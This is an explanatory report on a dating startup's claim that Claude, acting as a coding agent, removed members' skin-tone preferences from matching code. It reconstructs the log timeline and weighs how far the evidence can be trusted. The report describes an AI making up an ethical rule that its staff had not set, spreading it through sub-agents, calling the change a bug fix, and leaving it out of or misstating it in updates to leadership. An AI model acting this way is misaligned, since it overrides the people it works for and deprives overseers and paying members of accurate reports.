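# Keeper's claim that Claude removed skin-tone preferences from its matchmaking code and called it a bug fix

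## What is Keeper, and how did an AI agent come to write its matching code?

On 27 November 2026, Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking startup Keeper, accused Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, of changing his company's software against his engineers' instructions. Keeper had been using Claude to write code. Kozloski wrote on X that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). He also accused it of sabotaging a separate model that estimates members' IQ. He then posted a timeline made from excerpts of Claude's logs, Slack messages and code history. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude to sabotage work, and attributes some such complaints to "overcaution", its word for Claude getting too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task.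 Kozloski has not published the full records, but he has offered to show them to independent researchers by live screenshare, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*.

### The company and its promise

Kozloski and Wes Myers, now the chief operating officer, started Keeper in 2022. In *5 Questions With Family Studies*, an early interview with ElHage, Kozloski gave as his reasons about a decade on dating apps, his parents' divorce, and a belief that fewer marriages mean fewer children. The service is for people who want to marry, and it introduces them to one candidate at a time. In a December 2025 press release, Keeper (2025) announced that it had raised $4 million the year before in a round led by the investment firms Lightbank and Lakehouse Ventures. More than 1.5 million people had signed up by then, and about 300,000 had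 created full accounts, according to Global Dating Insights' *AI Dating Startup Keeper Raises $4M to Build ‘Soulmate’ Platform*. Keeper advertises that one in ten first dates succeeds, but it sometimes defines success as marriage and sometimes as a long-term relationship. It had not disclosed how many matches it had made.

Women can use the service free. Men pay for each date and sign what Keeper calls a marriage bounty. Kozloski put the average contract at $50,000 in the AlleyWatch interview *Keeper Raises $4M to Build Fully Automated Matchmaking That Actually Works*. Men owe the money once the couple marry, have a child, live together for a year or stay together for 18 months, whichever comes first, so Keeper earns most of its money from matches that last.

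In return, Keeper offers close attention to what each member asks for. Members may name any trait that matters to them, according to Keeper's *Frequently asked questions*, and the company introduces people only when each meets the other's standards, "within a small margin of flexibility". An article on the company's site by Keeper (2026) put it more strongly: "Keeper will never override your stated criteria for a match." When a member states no preference, the software uses assumptions from evolutionary psychology about what men and women want on average. Keeper (2025) told members that a stated preference takes precedence over those assumptions. If the code discards a stated preference, the software may therefore apply the assumptions instead, and the member does not get the service they paid for.

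### What members write about looks

*The Science of Dating Preferences* (Myers, 2024) mentions ordinary wishes, such as height and hair colour, alongside very particular ones, such as "aquiline noses", "forearm veins" and a partner who "does not have a septum piercing". It reports an average of 33 preferences per person, most of which people struggle to name until asked.

Better numbers come from two articles that the sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft wrote from data Kozloski supplied. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Do Men Want in a Wife?* reports that 243,183 women and 45,900 men had completed Keeper's sign-up questions. Keeper asks about appearance and ethnicity in separate prompts. Under appearance, 16.9% of women and 8.4% of men mention hair, and 10.0% of women and 5.4% of men mention eyes, according to the institute's *What Women on a Matchmaking Site Are Looking for in a Husband*.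 About 26% of women and 23% of men name a preferred ethnicity. 50.9% of women and 56.0% of men went on to mark appearance as very important or non-negotiable, in an optional step that many members skip.

Neither article counts skin tone. A member who cares about it might write it under appearance, or might name an ethnicity as an approximation. The two overlap, but a preference for light skin doesn't specify an ancestry, and skin tone varies a good deal within an ethnicity. Software can treat them as one kind of information or as two, and the choice matters in the Keeper logs, where a restriction on ethnicity reportedly spread to skin tone.

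### From a written wish to a ranked list

A member sorts preferences into four tiers: non-negotiable, very important, somewhat important and nice to have. Keeper introduced the tiers in August 2025, according to its release log, *What we've been up to* (2026). Since November 2025, a single entry can hold several preferences under one importance rating, such as "Tall, red hair, green eyes", and the AI has to separate them. A rule that discards a whole entry because of one phrase therefore also discards the other preferences in it.

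The software then ranks candidates in stages. A fast first pass compares structured data, which is stored as numbers or categories. Slower methods, including language models, read the free text of the remaining candidates. AI vision models check photographs against the member's appearance preferences, and a human matchmaker briefly reviews the proposed match at the end. The October 2025 release that introduced the fast first pass also changed how the software handled ethnicity preferences, so that rankings would stay consistent with what members had entered. Keeper was therefore deliberately maintaining these preferences a year before the disputed edits.

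The edits concern Keeper's attraction model, which predicts whom a member will find attractive. Kozloski considers attraction the most important part of a match, ahead of shared values, and the company has built its own model, keeper-1, to score it, as reported in Global Dating Insights' *Keeper Launches Custom AI Model to Score Physical Attraction*. Press accounts of the dispute do not make clear whether Claude was editing keeper-1.

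Keeper has not published the formula it uses, but a simple model of this type would combine two sources of information. One is the member's taste, which Keeper learns from the ratings members give to other people's photographs. The other is what the member wrote. The software turns the written wish into a small record holding a trait, a desired value and a weight, for example hair, red, 3. It looks up the same trait for each candidate and adds the weight where the two agree:

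score = predicted taste + the sum of the weights of all the wishes that the candidate meets

Suppose a member's photo ratings predict a taste score of 7 for a brown-haired candidate and 5 for a red-haired one. The member's wish for red hair adds 3 points, which puts the red-haired candidate ahead, 8 to 7. If the record of that wish is deleted, the brown-haired candidate leads 7 to 5. The program still runs without an error and produces a plausible ranked list, and nothing in the list shows that a wish is missing.

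### Who sees what when an agent writes the code

AI has two separate roles at Keeper. The matchmaking product runs on the company's own models and outside models, including OpenAI's. In this dispute, Claude was the programmer. The press has not reported when or why Keeper gave it that job. Kozloski's timeline starts in mid-October 2026, with an engineer already giving Claude instructions about look preferences. Keeper is a small company that announced 21 product releases between August 2025 and April 2026, so it is easy to see why a coding tool would appeal to it.

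A coding agent is a language model connected to tools. The model receives an instruction in plain English and outputs a command to, for example, open a file, change some lines or run a program. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without a person typing anything.

The following example is a harmless job with invented details, but its mechanisms all appear in Faisal's account of how Claude operated at Keeper. An engineer at Keeper wants hair colour to count in the attraction model and tells the agent to add it and keep it unless the predictions get worse.

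The main agent first starts a sub-agent, a second copy of the model, to draw up a plan. The sub-agent gets a written brief, reads the relevant code and sends back perhaps ten lines: find hair colour in the member's entry, find it in the candidate's photographs, add a weight, test. The main agent typically works from this plan and does not receive everything the sub-agent read or considered. The engineer can read the plan if the set-up displays it, but many engineers let the work continue without stopping to check, since that is why they use an agent.

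Next the main agent edits the code, and a second helper criticises the result. The helper reports that the list of hair colours lacks auburn and that bald candidates cause a crash, and the main agent fixes both problems. These exchanges may all be in the logs, but no person has to approve them, and nobody sees them unless they open the logs. The engineer would welcome these two fixes despite not having asked for them, but a suggestion the engineer would not welcome can enter the code in the same way.

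The next step is testing. A unit test automatically checks that one piece of code gives the expected output for a given input. Here the input might be "red hair, very important" and the expected output the record "hair, red, 3". The engineer usually sees only that the test passed. Agents often write the tests as well as the code, so a pass may show only that the two agree. If the agent had written a test that expected an empty record, code that discarded the member's preference would have passed.

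The engineer also asked the agent to check the predictions. The agent sets aside some of the photo ratings that members have given, has the model predict them with and without hair colour, and compares the errors. This gives the engineer two numbers for judging accuracy, but the engineer can learn little from them about how the agent handled any one member's entry.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change with a written description, submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main code. The reviewer can see every added and deleted line, and this is the main point at which a person is supposed to look at the work itself. Reading a forty-line change takes a few minutes, but a busy reviewer with four thousand lines to check is likely to rely on the description, which the agent also wrote.

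Finally, the agent may draft a message for Slack, the workplace chat service, reporting that hair colour now counts in the attraction model and that all tests pass. Managers who do not read code may have no other information about the change. If the agent cuts a longer draft down to those two facts, the managers cannot tell from the message what it left out.

Members see the least, since they get one match at a time, often after months of waiting, and never see the ranked list behind it. A member who asked for red hair and meets a brown-haired candidate with thirty other desired qualities could reasonably assume that Keeper had nobody closer. A human matchmaker who compared the candidate with the member's original words might notice the mismatch, but would not see the red-haired candidates the software had already ranked too low to propose. Kozloski had told AlleyWatch that he expected to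 remove the matchmaker from the process entirely in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter before the disputed edits. It is unclear from press accounts of the dispute whether he had done so.

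## What do the published logs show, step by step?

Kozloski posted his timeline, which he called receipts, on X on 27 and 28 November. Faisal gives the fullest account of it, covering 15 October to 19 November. Antipov (2026), in *Наняли программиста, получили цензора. Разработчики обвинили Claude в скрытом саботаже*, a report for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, adds a code change of 6 November that Faisal leaves out. Mark (2026), in *Claude secretly rewrites dating app code. Deletes skin-tone preferences*, adds several details that neither Faisal nor Antipov mentions, but they carry less weight because the piece is a short blog post that relies on Kozloski's posts and another outlet's articles.

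Almost everything in the three reports is paraphrase. Keeper also used Google's model Gemini 4 Neon to summarise the logs, which takes the reader a step further from the originals. The reports quote only two phrases of Claude's, "protected trait" and "two real problems", and both come from Mark. The table lists who wrote to whom at each step and what form the evidence takes in the press.

| Date (2026) | Writer and reader | Form of the evidence | Reported by |
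|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Engineer to Claude | Instruction, in summary | Faisal |
| 20 October | Machine-learning lead to Claude | Request and Claude's agreement, in summary | Faisal |
| 20 October, about an hour later | Planning sub-agent to main agent | Plan, in summary, with two words quoted | Faisal, Mark |
| 20 October, half an hour after that | Critic sub-agent to main agent | Criticism, in summary | Faisal |
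| 22 October | Claude, in its own log | Log entry, in summary | Faisal |
| 22 October | Claude to leadership | Slack update, in summary | Faisal |
| 22 October, later | Claude to an engineer | Message, in summary | Faisal |
| 22 October, later | Sub-agent, in the code | Code change, in summary | Faisal |
| 6 November | Claude to a reviewer | Code change, in summary | Antipov |
| 19 November | Claude to leadership | Draft update, in summary | Faisal, Mark |
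| No date | Unit test | Exhibit that Kozloski posted, described | Faisal |

### What Keeper's staff asked for

On 15 October a Keeper engineer told Claude to benchmark every look preference that members had stated, and named hair colour, eye colour and skin tone. The benchmark would compare the attraction model's accuracy with and without each preference. The engineer had therefore told Claude from the first day that skin tone counted as a look preference.

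Five days later, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked for the attraction model to take the ethnicities of both people in a pair as inputs.

The software applies a member's stated preference for light skin only to that member's matches, but using ethnicity as an input can affect everyone's. If the software has both people's ethnicities, it can learn from past photo ratings how members of one group tend to rate members of another. It will then raise or lower the predicted score of every such pair, even when neither person stated a preference. A company might reasonably want to use stated preferences without using ethnicity as an input, or the reverse.

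The machine-learning lead also told Claude to keep each feature, meaning each piece of information the model uses, unless it hurt accuracy. Faisal reports that Claude agreed. Mark describes the instruction slightly differently, saying Claude was to keep a preference if it improved accuracy.

The two versions can give opposite results for a wish that few members express. Suppose that 6.5% of members with written look preferences ask for a particular skin tone (the share that Keeper later reported as affected), and that using the wish cuts the model's prediction error for those members by a tenth. If the model is about as accurate for them as for everyone else, the average error across the whole group falls by only 0.65% (0.065 times 10%). Random variation between test runs can easily hide a gain that small. The feature would then stay under Faisal's version but be removed under Mark's. Accuracy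 is the test in both versions, but neither writer reports that Claude justified the removal with an accuracy figure.

### How the restriction reached skin tone

About an hour after Claude agreed to the request, the planning sub-agent labelled ethnicity a protected trait, a term from discrimination law for characteristics such as race. The machine-learning lead had said to include ethnicity unless it hurt accuracy, but the sub-agent's plan excluded it unless leadership approved it.

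Around half an hour later, a critic sub-agent extended the restriction to skin tone. This affected Keeper's members more than a block on ethnicity as an input, which would have left their written wishes alone and held up only the request of 20 October. The extended restriction also conflicted with the engineer's instruction of 15 October and with Keeper's promise to follow what members ask for.

Reports differ on this part. Mark attributes both steps to the planning agent and does not mention a critic. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's coverage, says that an engineer was trying to let members match by the ethnicity and skin colour they wanted, and that Claude apparently interfered. If so, Claude may have blocked stated ethnicity preferences as well. But the audit finding, the unit test and the percentages that Kozloski published all concern skin tone,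 and none of the reports gives an example of a member losing a stated ethnicity preference.

According to 凤凰网, Kozloski says the logs very clearly show Claude making up ethical rules and laundering them through its sub-agents. "Laundering" suggests a plan to disguise where the rule came from, which the sequence alone can't establish, but the word describes the effect fairly well. The rule started as one sub-agent's label and reached the next agent as part of a plan. The planner and the critic are copies of the same model, so the critic's agreement was hardly an independent second opinion, and no person at Keeper had approved anything.

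### Four records from 22 October

Faisal reports that on 22 October Claude wrote in its log that the restriction would stand unless one person, the machine-learning lead, objected. The plan from two days earlier had required leadership's approval before the model could use ethnicity. The lead had already told Claude to keep features unless they hurt accuracy, and Faisal mentions no message in which Claude raised the matter with the lead again.

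Claude then shortened a Slack update to leadership, and the shorter version no longer mentioned skin tone. It is unclear whether it still mentioned ethnicity. If it did, Keeper's leaders could have believed that Claude was holding back one sensitive input until they decided, without knowing that members' written wishes were also affected.

Later that day Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences should be kept. Around the same time, another sub-agent was removing them and presenting this as a correction. It is unclear from Faisal's account which came first. If the message did, it may have been consistent with the code at the time. Claude was also saying what should happen, which is a weaker claim than saying what the code did. Still, an engineer who received that message would have had little reason to check the code.

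Mark also says the agent that enforced the rule had been told not to make design decisions. Mark gives no date, but the description fits the sub-agent of 22 October. The rule was already in the plan by then, so the sub-agent may have been following what looked like a settled design.

### A bug fix and a clean report

Antipov says the change of 6 November passed review disguised as a bug fix. It is unclear how this change relates to the removal of 22 October. The sub-agent may have written a single change in October that a reviewer approved fifteen days later, in which case Keeper's staff had about two weeks to notice it before it went in. Or there may have been two changes, for instance one in experimental code and one in the production code that serves members, which would mean Claude twice presented an unrequested restriction as a bug fix.

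A reviewer of a bug fix mainly checks that the software now does what it was supposed to do and that nothing else breaks, but when a change alters what the software is supposed to do, someone has to decide whether the company wants that. Mark reports that Claude described the change as fixing "two real problems", without naming them. If one of the problems was that the model still used skin-tone preferences, Claude had listed as a defect something Keeper's staff had asked for.

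Kozloski has conceded that Claude "did not hide every trace". The change appeared in a status line (a short note on the work's progress) and in a pull-request description, which weakens his original accusation that Claude acted "silently". If the description belonged to the pull request of 6 November, the reviewer had written notice of the removal and approved it anyway, perhaps because it was described as a repair.

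On 19 November Claude drafted an update for leadership saying that all stated preferences were working, with no mention of the exclusions. Mark says Claude told leadership this, while Faisal mentions only a draft, which could have misled leadership only if it was sent. Mark also writes, though Faisal does not, that Claude acknowledged in its own notes at the time that the code was dropping skin-tone preferences. If so, the correct information was on file when Claude wrote the wrong statement, and it is less likely that Claude was unaware of what the code did. How much less likely depends on the exact wording of those notes and whether Claude had them in its working text as it wrote the draft.

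Mark says that, at the end of the sequence, another AI agent copied the restriction into a new project. Coding agents commonly read existing code to learn how a company does things, and a rule in production code looks like company practice. Keeper would therefore have to search its other projects for the restriction as well as repair the attraction model. Kozloski announced the audit's findings eight days after the draft update.

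### What the unit test shows

The most concrete example is a unit test that Kozloski shared, in which a member has marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important". The code drops the whole entry, including the preference for blue eyes.

The software should split the entry into two records: skin tone, light, very important; and eye colour, blue, very important. A programmer who wanted to exclude only skin tone would let the software split the entry and then delete the first record, so the attraction model would still receive the wish for blue eyes. A cruder method would produce the result in the exhibit. It would search the member's text for a mention of skin tone and, if it found one, discard the text before splitting it. Antipov describes the filter this way, saying it deleted any written description that mentioned skin tone, along with eye colour, hair and build. Taken literally, that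 would also affect a member who wrote "any skin tone, but athletic and dark-haired", who has no skin-tone preference but would lose the other two wishes.

This example uses invented numbers to show how this affects a ranking. Each score follows the previous section's formula, predicted taste plus a weight for each wish met. A "very important" wish adds 3 points if met.

| Candidate | Predicted taste | Both wishes kept | Only skin tone removed | Whole entry dropped |
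|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light skin, blue eyes | 5 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| B: olive skin, blue eyes | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| C: olive skin, brown eyes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With the entry intact, A ranks first. With the narrow filter, B ranks first, and the member still meets someone with blue eyes. With the filter in the exhibit, C ranks first, although C meets neither wish and the member called both very important. Nobody in the reported exchanges had objected to eye colour, and an agent that only wanted to keep skin tone out of the model had no reason to remove it, so the loss of eye colour looks more like careless programming than part of the rule.

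How to interpret the test depends partly on who wrote it, and Faisal doesn't say. Claude may have written it together with the filter, with an empty result as the expected output. In that case the code was meant to drop the blue eyes, and anyone who opened the test file could have seen that. If Keeper's engineers wrote the test after the audit to demonstrate the fault, it shows what the code did but not what Claude intended.

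### How many members lost something

In its own evaluation, Keeper found that the code had discarded the look preferences of about 6.5% of the members who had written any. In nearly a quarter of those cases, according to Antipov, the filter also removed unrelated traits. Mark lists hair colour, eye colour and body build among those traits.

Out of 1,000 members with written look preferences, about 65 would have lost an entry. Roughly 16 of them would have lost something besides skin tone, and the other 49 or so would presumably have lost an entry about skin tone alone. The figure of 16 assumes one dropped entry per member. Mark counts dropped preferences while Antipov counts cases, and a member can write several entries, so the share of people could be somewhat different. A narrower filter would have kept the 16 members' hair, eye and build preferences, but all 65 would still have lost their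 skin-tone preferences.

The percentages come from Keeper's evaluation data, and the reports don't convert them into a number of customers or show how many introductions changed. Dropping a preference changes a match only if it changes which candidate ranks first, and in many cases the same person would have ranked first anyway. Keeper says it has started to restore the affected preferences. There are no comparable figures for Kozloski's separate allegation about the IQ model because he is still assembling the evidence.

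### Adding the rule, calling it a fix, leaving it out

Kozloski's accusation covers three acts, and each could have happened without the other two.

Claude's first action was to add the rule, which caused members to lose their preferences. This change is visible in the code regardless of how Claude described it. If Claude had done only this, in a pull request titled "stop using skin-tone preferences", a reviewer could have quickly rejected it. Keeper would have lost some working time, and no member would have noticed.

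Calling the rule a fix affected the reviewer. It is a form of misreporting, which means describing work in a way that gives the reader a false picture of it, whether or not this was intended. The code doesn't show how misleading the pull-request descriptions were. A description might have been labeled a bug fix but still stated in its second line that the model would now ignore skin tone. That would be a poor label on a disclosed change, which is much less serious than a description that gave readers no way to learn of the restriction. Kozloski's concession suggests that at least one description did disclose the change.

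Leaving the rule out of later reports affected the leadership, who had the authority to reverse it and, under the sub-agent's own plan, were supposed to decide on it. The Slack update of 22 October was incomplete, as short messages usually are. The draft of 19 November was a more serious omission because, as both Faisal and Mark describe it, it falsely reported that all stated preferences were working when the code was discarding some of them.

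## How far can the logs be trusted?

Keeper supplied all the evidence about Claude's edits, and a second AI model produced much of it. Kozloski first asked Gemini 4 Neon to look for sabotage by Anthropic models. An engineer then pulled quotations from Claude's logs, Slack and the code history, Neon summarised them, and Kozloski posted four redacted exhibits. Journalists worked from his posts. Pearl discusses the receipts only "assuming Kozloski's description is accurate", and Antipov noted on 30 November that no one had independently audited the case.

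Anthropic's reply doesn't settle whether the logs are genuine. Faisal describes the dispute as two readings of the same logs, but it is not clear that Anthropic has read them. In the passages Pearl quotes, Edwin Arbus, the Anthropic spokesperson who answered the complaints, refers to "some reports" and does not mention Keeper.

### A leading question to a rival's model

When Kozloski asked Neon to search, he named both the offence and the culprit. He could instead have asked it to list every change that made the code behave differently from what staff had requested, whoever wrote it. That search would also have turned up unrequested changes by Keeper's engineers, which would have shown how unusual Claude's were.

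*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a wrong hint from a user lowers a model's accuracy. The team, from Google DeepMind, took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a confident but false suggestion to each, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong place. The tasks and their correct answers stayed the same, so any fall in the score came from the hint. All five models tested lost accuracy on most of the benchmarks. On a set of command-line jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 67.9% to 61.7%.

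The hints in that experiment were always false, whereas Kozloski's suspicion may have been right. Models can also recover from a bad hint when they can check it. Agents that the researchers told always to follow the misleading suggestion still solved 50.2% to 60.6% of a set of software repairs, because they could run tests and correct themselves. Neon could have checked whether a line of code deletes a member's entry, but it had no comparable test for whether the deletion was sabotage. The leading question is therefore more likely to have affected Neon's interpretation of the code than its description of what the code does.

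Google competes with Anthropic, so Neon may have a commercial bias, though nothing in the reports on Keeper points to one. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German news report, points out that some of that week's complaints relied on a competing model as the assessor. But a model from another company is also less likely than another copy of Claude to share Claude's blind spots. Neon was also the auditor in a second complaint, after the developer Astropulse had it examine his projects and it reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow his tools down. Two findings from one auditor support each other less than findings from two different auditors would.

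### How often model reviewers report faults that are not there

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws with groups of agents, gives good reason to check a model auditor's findings. More than 80 agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious flaw that did not exist, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single test exposed the error after argument among the agents had failed to.

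The same paper describes how the curl project, which maintains a common tool for transferring data, paid outsiders to report security flaws. The project permanently closed the scheme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Those submitters hoped to earn a reward and had little to lose by being wrong, so the figure is better evidence about careless use of models than about a company's audit of its own code.

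The choice of model also matters. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared coding agents on 24 real projects and modules. Anthropic's Claude Code reported 131 warnings, and OpenAI's Codex reported 44. The study found that some of the code Codex flagged as vulnerable was harmless. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that elaborate instructions could make this error more likely. The models also gave persuasive explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their verdicts.

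Models can also err in the accused's favour. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between machine-learning research proposals, one of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. Models often preferred the damaged one, sometimes because they repeated its plausible justification or mistook extra detail for rigour. An auditor with this weakness could accept a pull request's description of a change as a bug fix, so Neon may have missed other unrequested changes at Keeper.

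None of these results measures how often Neon is wrong when it searches for sabotage. Even an accurate auditor can produce mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare. Suppose Neon examined 2,000 code changes, two of which overrode an instruction. If it caught both and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 1,998, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and only two of its roughly 22 findings (9%) would be correct.

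Someone therefore has to check each finding separately. For skin tone, the unit test does that without relying on Neon's judgment.

### Quotations, summaries and redactions

The engineer who chose the quotations could have accidentally left out something important. For example, a Slack search for "skin tone" would miss a manager's reply that said only "fine, leave it out for now", even though that reply would show that the manager had approved the rule. The selection was not entirely one-sided, since Kozloski acknowledges that Claude disclosed the change in some places.

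Summarising adds another risk, because models tend to trust a written record over other evidence. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied how models decide an agent's next step when the record of an action conflicts with what happened. In a simulated household, the software returned the message "Nothing happens" after a failed action. If the record listed the action as successful, the models moved on to the next step anyway in 80% to 97% of cases. In another part of the study, models wrote 200 summaries, and 78 of them (39%) reported that an action had succeeded although the models could see evidence that it had not.

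Keeper's logs mix Claude's statements about its work with the work itself, so a summary could go wrong in the same way. If Claude had logged that it removed skin tone from a trial version, Neon could have summarised this as removing it from the live service. Small changes of wording also matter. If Claude's message to an engineer on 22 October said that skin-tone preferences should be kept once leadership approved, the message would be much easier to reconcile with the removal that day.

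Keeper has obvious reasons to redact its exhibits, which could contain members' private preferences, employees' names and valuable code. But redacting names can also hide who approved a change or wrote the unit test.

### What Keeper has not published

Drew Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, a post on his technology blog, complained that the week's accusations against Claude relied on screenshots or hearsay. He had yet to see anyone release full traces, meaning complete records of an agent's session, or an experiment that others could repeat. Kozloski's receipts are more detailed than most, but they are still excerpts. An outside investigator would need at least the following:

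- The full transcripts, including the briefs that the main agent gave its sub-agents. These would show whether anyone at Keeper approved the restriction, and what text Claude had in front of it when it drafted the update of 19 November.
- The complete pull requests, with every changed line, the descriptions and the reviewers' comments. They would show how clearly Claude disclosed the removal.
- The instruction files, which hold standing rules that an agent reads when it starts a job.
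- The evaluation data behind the figure of 6.5%, with the number of members and the method of counting.
- Neon's exact prompt and its whole answer, including any findings that turned out to be wrong.

Keeper's instruction files could change the story most. If they told agents to get approval before using sensitive personal data, for example, then the planning sub-agent applied an existing company policy too broadly when it blocked ethnicity. The accusation that Claude made up the rule is much stronger if the files contained nothing like that.

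Full transcripts matter partly because a model's reasoning can differ from its messages to people. Wu and colleagues tested three Gemini models in simulated customer service. The models' reasoning usually identified the customer's suggestion as wrong, but in 23.0% to 33.8% of those cases, depending on the model, their messages never told the customer.

Kozloski offered independent researchers a live screenshare, which would fill some of these gaps. A researcher could choose which files to open, search for approvals that the excerpts omit, and ask Keeper to run the filter on a newly written entry. But Keeper's staff would still control the computer, and the researcher might leave without copies for anyone else to check. Faisal, writing on 29 November, treated the researchers' findings as still to come.

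Anthropic might be able to check the logs. KIberblick reports that Arbus asked affected users to send their session ID, which identifies a particular run of Claude Code. If Keeper used that tool and sent the ID, Anthropic could compare the excerpts with whatever records it holds. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but Keeper could easily dispute a claimed mismatch in public if it had the full logs.

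### The IQ allegation

Kozloski also accused Claude of having "intentionally sabotaged our IQ estimation model". He said this accusation came from the same examination of Claude's work as the skin-tone finding. According to Antipov, he had still not published the relevant logs by 30 November. Neither Antipov nor Faisal describes what Claude changed, when, or how much worse the model became.

This claim is also harder to prove. One example is enough to show that code deletes a preference, but a prediction model can perform badly for many reasons. Suppose the average error of Keeper's estimates rose from 9 IQ points to 11 after Claude edited the code. The cause might be sabotage, an ordinary bug, or a less informative sample of members. Keeper could check whether the sample was the cause by running the old and new code several times on the same data. To tell sabotage from a bug, it would need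 records showing that Claude expected the change to do damage.

The skin-tone records make the IQ allegation somewhat more plausible, because an agent that restricted one sensitive feature might restrict another. They are not evidence that it did, and restricting a feature would not by itself be intentional sabotage.

### Why an apology is poor evidence

Some users have treated Claude's admissions as proof. Three days before Kozloski's post, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. Pearl reports that he wrote that Claude "will admit 'it was a mistake'" but not explain itself. Breunig thinks such admissions are worthless as evidence because a model will almost always apologise when confronted, even if its choice was good. He invites readers to test this by pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work.

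He sees some use in asking a model for its reasons, because the answer often points to a stray remark hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look up. But he would treat the explanation itself with caution, and he quotes Anthropic's system card for its recent models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to show that the models' own responses give the same warning. When researchers asked Mythos 5.2 about the document that sets out its intended values, it endorsed the document, but every response added that nobody should trust the endorsement because Anthropic had trained the model on that text.

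Breunig also cites the DeepMind paper by Wu and colleagues, which supports him only indirectly. Its experiments measured whether models follow bad suggestions while doing a task, not whether they apologize when accused of past misconduct. The paper does show that a confident user can lead a model toward a false conclusion, and an accusation might have the same effect.

An apology from Claude would be good evidence of sabotage only if a model that had done nothing wrong seldom apologised. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claude sabotaged a project, and that it would apologise 95% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it had not. An apology then raises the chance of sabotage only to about 10.5%.

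A model asked about an old session is in a weak position to explain what it did. It can reread whatever text remains from that session, but it has no separate memory of why it chose one action over another, so its explanation is new text written in response to the accusation.

If Keeper's dated records are genuine, Claude wrote the log entry of 22 October five weeks before Kozloski publicly accused it, so his accusation can't have influenced the wording. The entry would then show what Claude wrote at the time, though it may not accurately explain what caused Claude's behaviour. Code is better evidence of what the software did, because anyone who has it can run it again.

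Many agent logs are ordinary text files that a person could edit. Code history is harder to alter without anyone noticing if Keeper uses Git, the most common system for storing it. Git gives each saved change an identifier calculated from its contents and from the identifier of the change before it. Altering an October change would therefore give every later change a new identifier, and older copies on other computers would no longer match. But Git accepts whatever date the user's computer supplies, so an investigator would also want the times recorded by the service that hosts the code.

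### Grading the claims

The grades below assume that the exhibits are genuine and that the press has described them correctly.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The code dropped a whole entry, including eye colour | Good | The unit test has a definite input and result, and Keeper can rerun it for a witness |
| The restriction went against what staff had asked for | Good | A dated instruction named skin tone, though an instruction file or an unpublished message could qualify it |
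| About 6.5% of members with written look preferences lost them | Weak | Keeper did the counting and has not published the data |
| Claude's messages misled reviewers and leadership | Weak | The answer depends on exact wording, and the press mostly has paraphrases |
| Claude knew that its draft of 19 November was wrong | Weak | Only Mark mentions the notes that would show this |
| Members received different matches as a result | None | Keeper has not published a comparison of matches with and without the filter |
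| Claude intended to harm Keeper | None | The reported entries describe a restriction and give no sign of a wish to do damage |
| Claude sabotaged the IQ model | None | Kozloski had published no logs for this claim by 30 November |

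## How did the accusation spread, and what did people object to?

Kozloski joined an argument that had started three days earlier over machine-learning research. Several developers had already told similar stories. The table lists the main posts in US Eastern time. X includes the posting time in each post's ID, so anyone can calculate these times from the links. Some outlets date the post by the developer Astropulse to 27 November because it was already past midnight in UTC, though still Thanksgiving evening in the United States.

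| Time (US Eastern) | Author | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November, 6:28 pm | Schirano | Accuses Claude of sabotaging research |
| 25 November, 8:03 pm | Arbus | Replies to Schirano |
| 26 November, 8:02 pm | Astropulse | Compares two image models |
| 27 November, 6:46 am | Kozloski | Accuses Claude of changing Keeper's code |
| 27 November, 9:38 am | Kozloski | Posts "receipts" |
| 27 November, 11:48 am | Astropulse | Reports an audit of his other projects |
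| 27 November, 2:05 pm | @coldhealing | Mocks Keeper's product |
| 27 November, 9:45 pm | Arbus | Denies that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage work |

### What Schirano and Astropulse alleged

Schirano runs the startup MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic as a contractor. He wrote that anyone who uses Claude for research will find that the models "try to sabotage the work at every stage", and that Anthropic should be held accountable. He had also built a skill called DoNotSabotage, which passes research work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The skill shows how frustrated he was, but it doesn't test whether Claude had damaged anything, and the passages the press quoted from his post don't describe a specific project.

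The post spread quickly. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reported 2.5 million views and 18,000 likes on 28 November, and *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (MadRobot, 2026) reported nearly 3 million views the same day. With that many views, many people will report similar experiences whether or not the claim is true. For example, if 1% of 2.5 million views came from different people who use Claude for machine learning, and 2% of those 25,000 people had recently had a project go badly wrong, 500 people would have a sincere story that seemed to confirm the post.

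Astropulse, who makes the pixel-art generator Retro Diffusion, doubted Schirano until he tried a comparison himself, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026). He showed pictures from two image models trained on his own work, one that he had built with Claude and one with Neon. He had trained the Claude version for 24,000 steps. (In each step, the software adjusts the model slightly after processing some examples.) The Neon version produced better pictures after only 4,000.

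Huxiu lists three faults that he found in the code:

- Claude froze the part of the model that handles the text prompt, although he had told it not to.
- It failed to store the numerical form of each caption, as he had asked, so the software calculated it again at every step.
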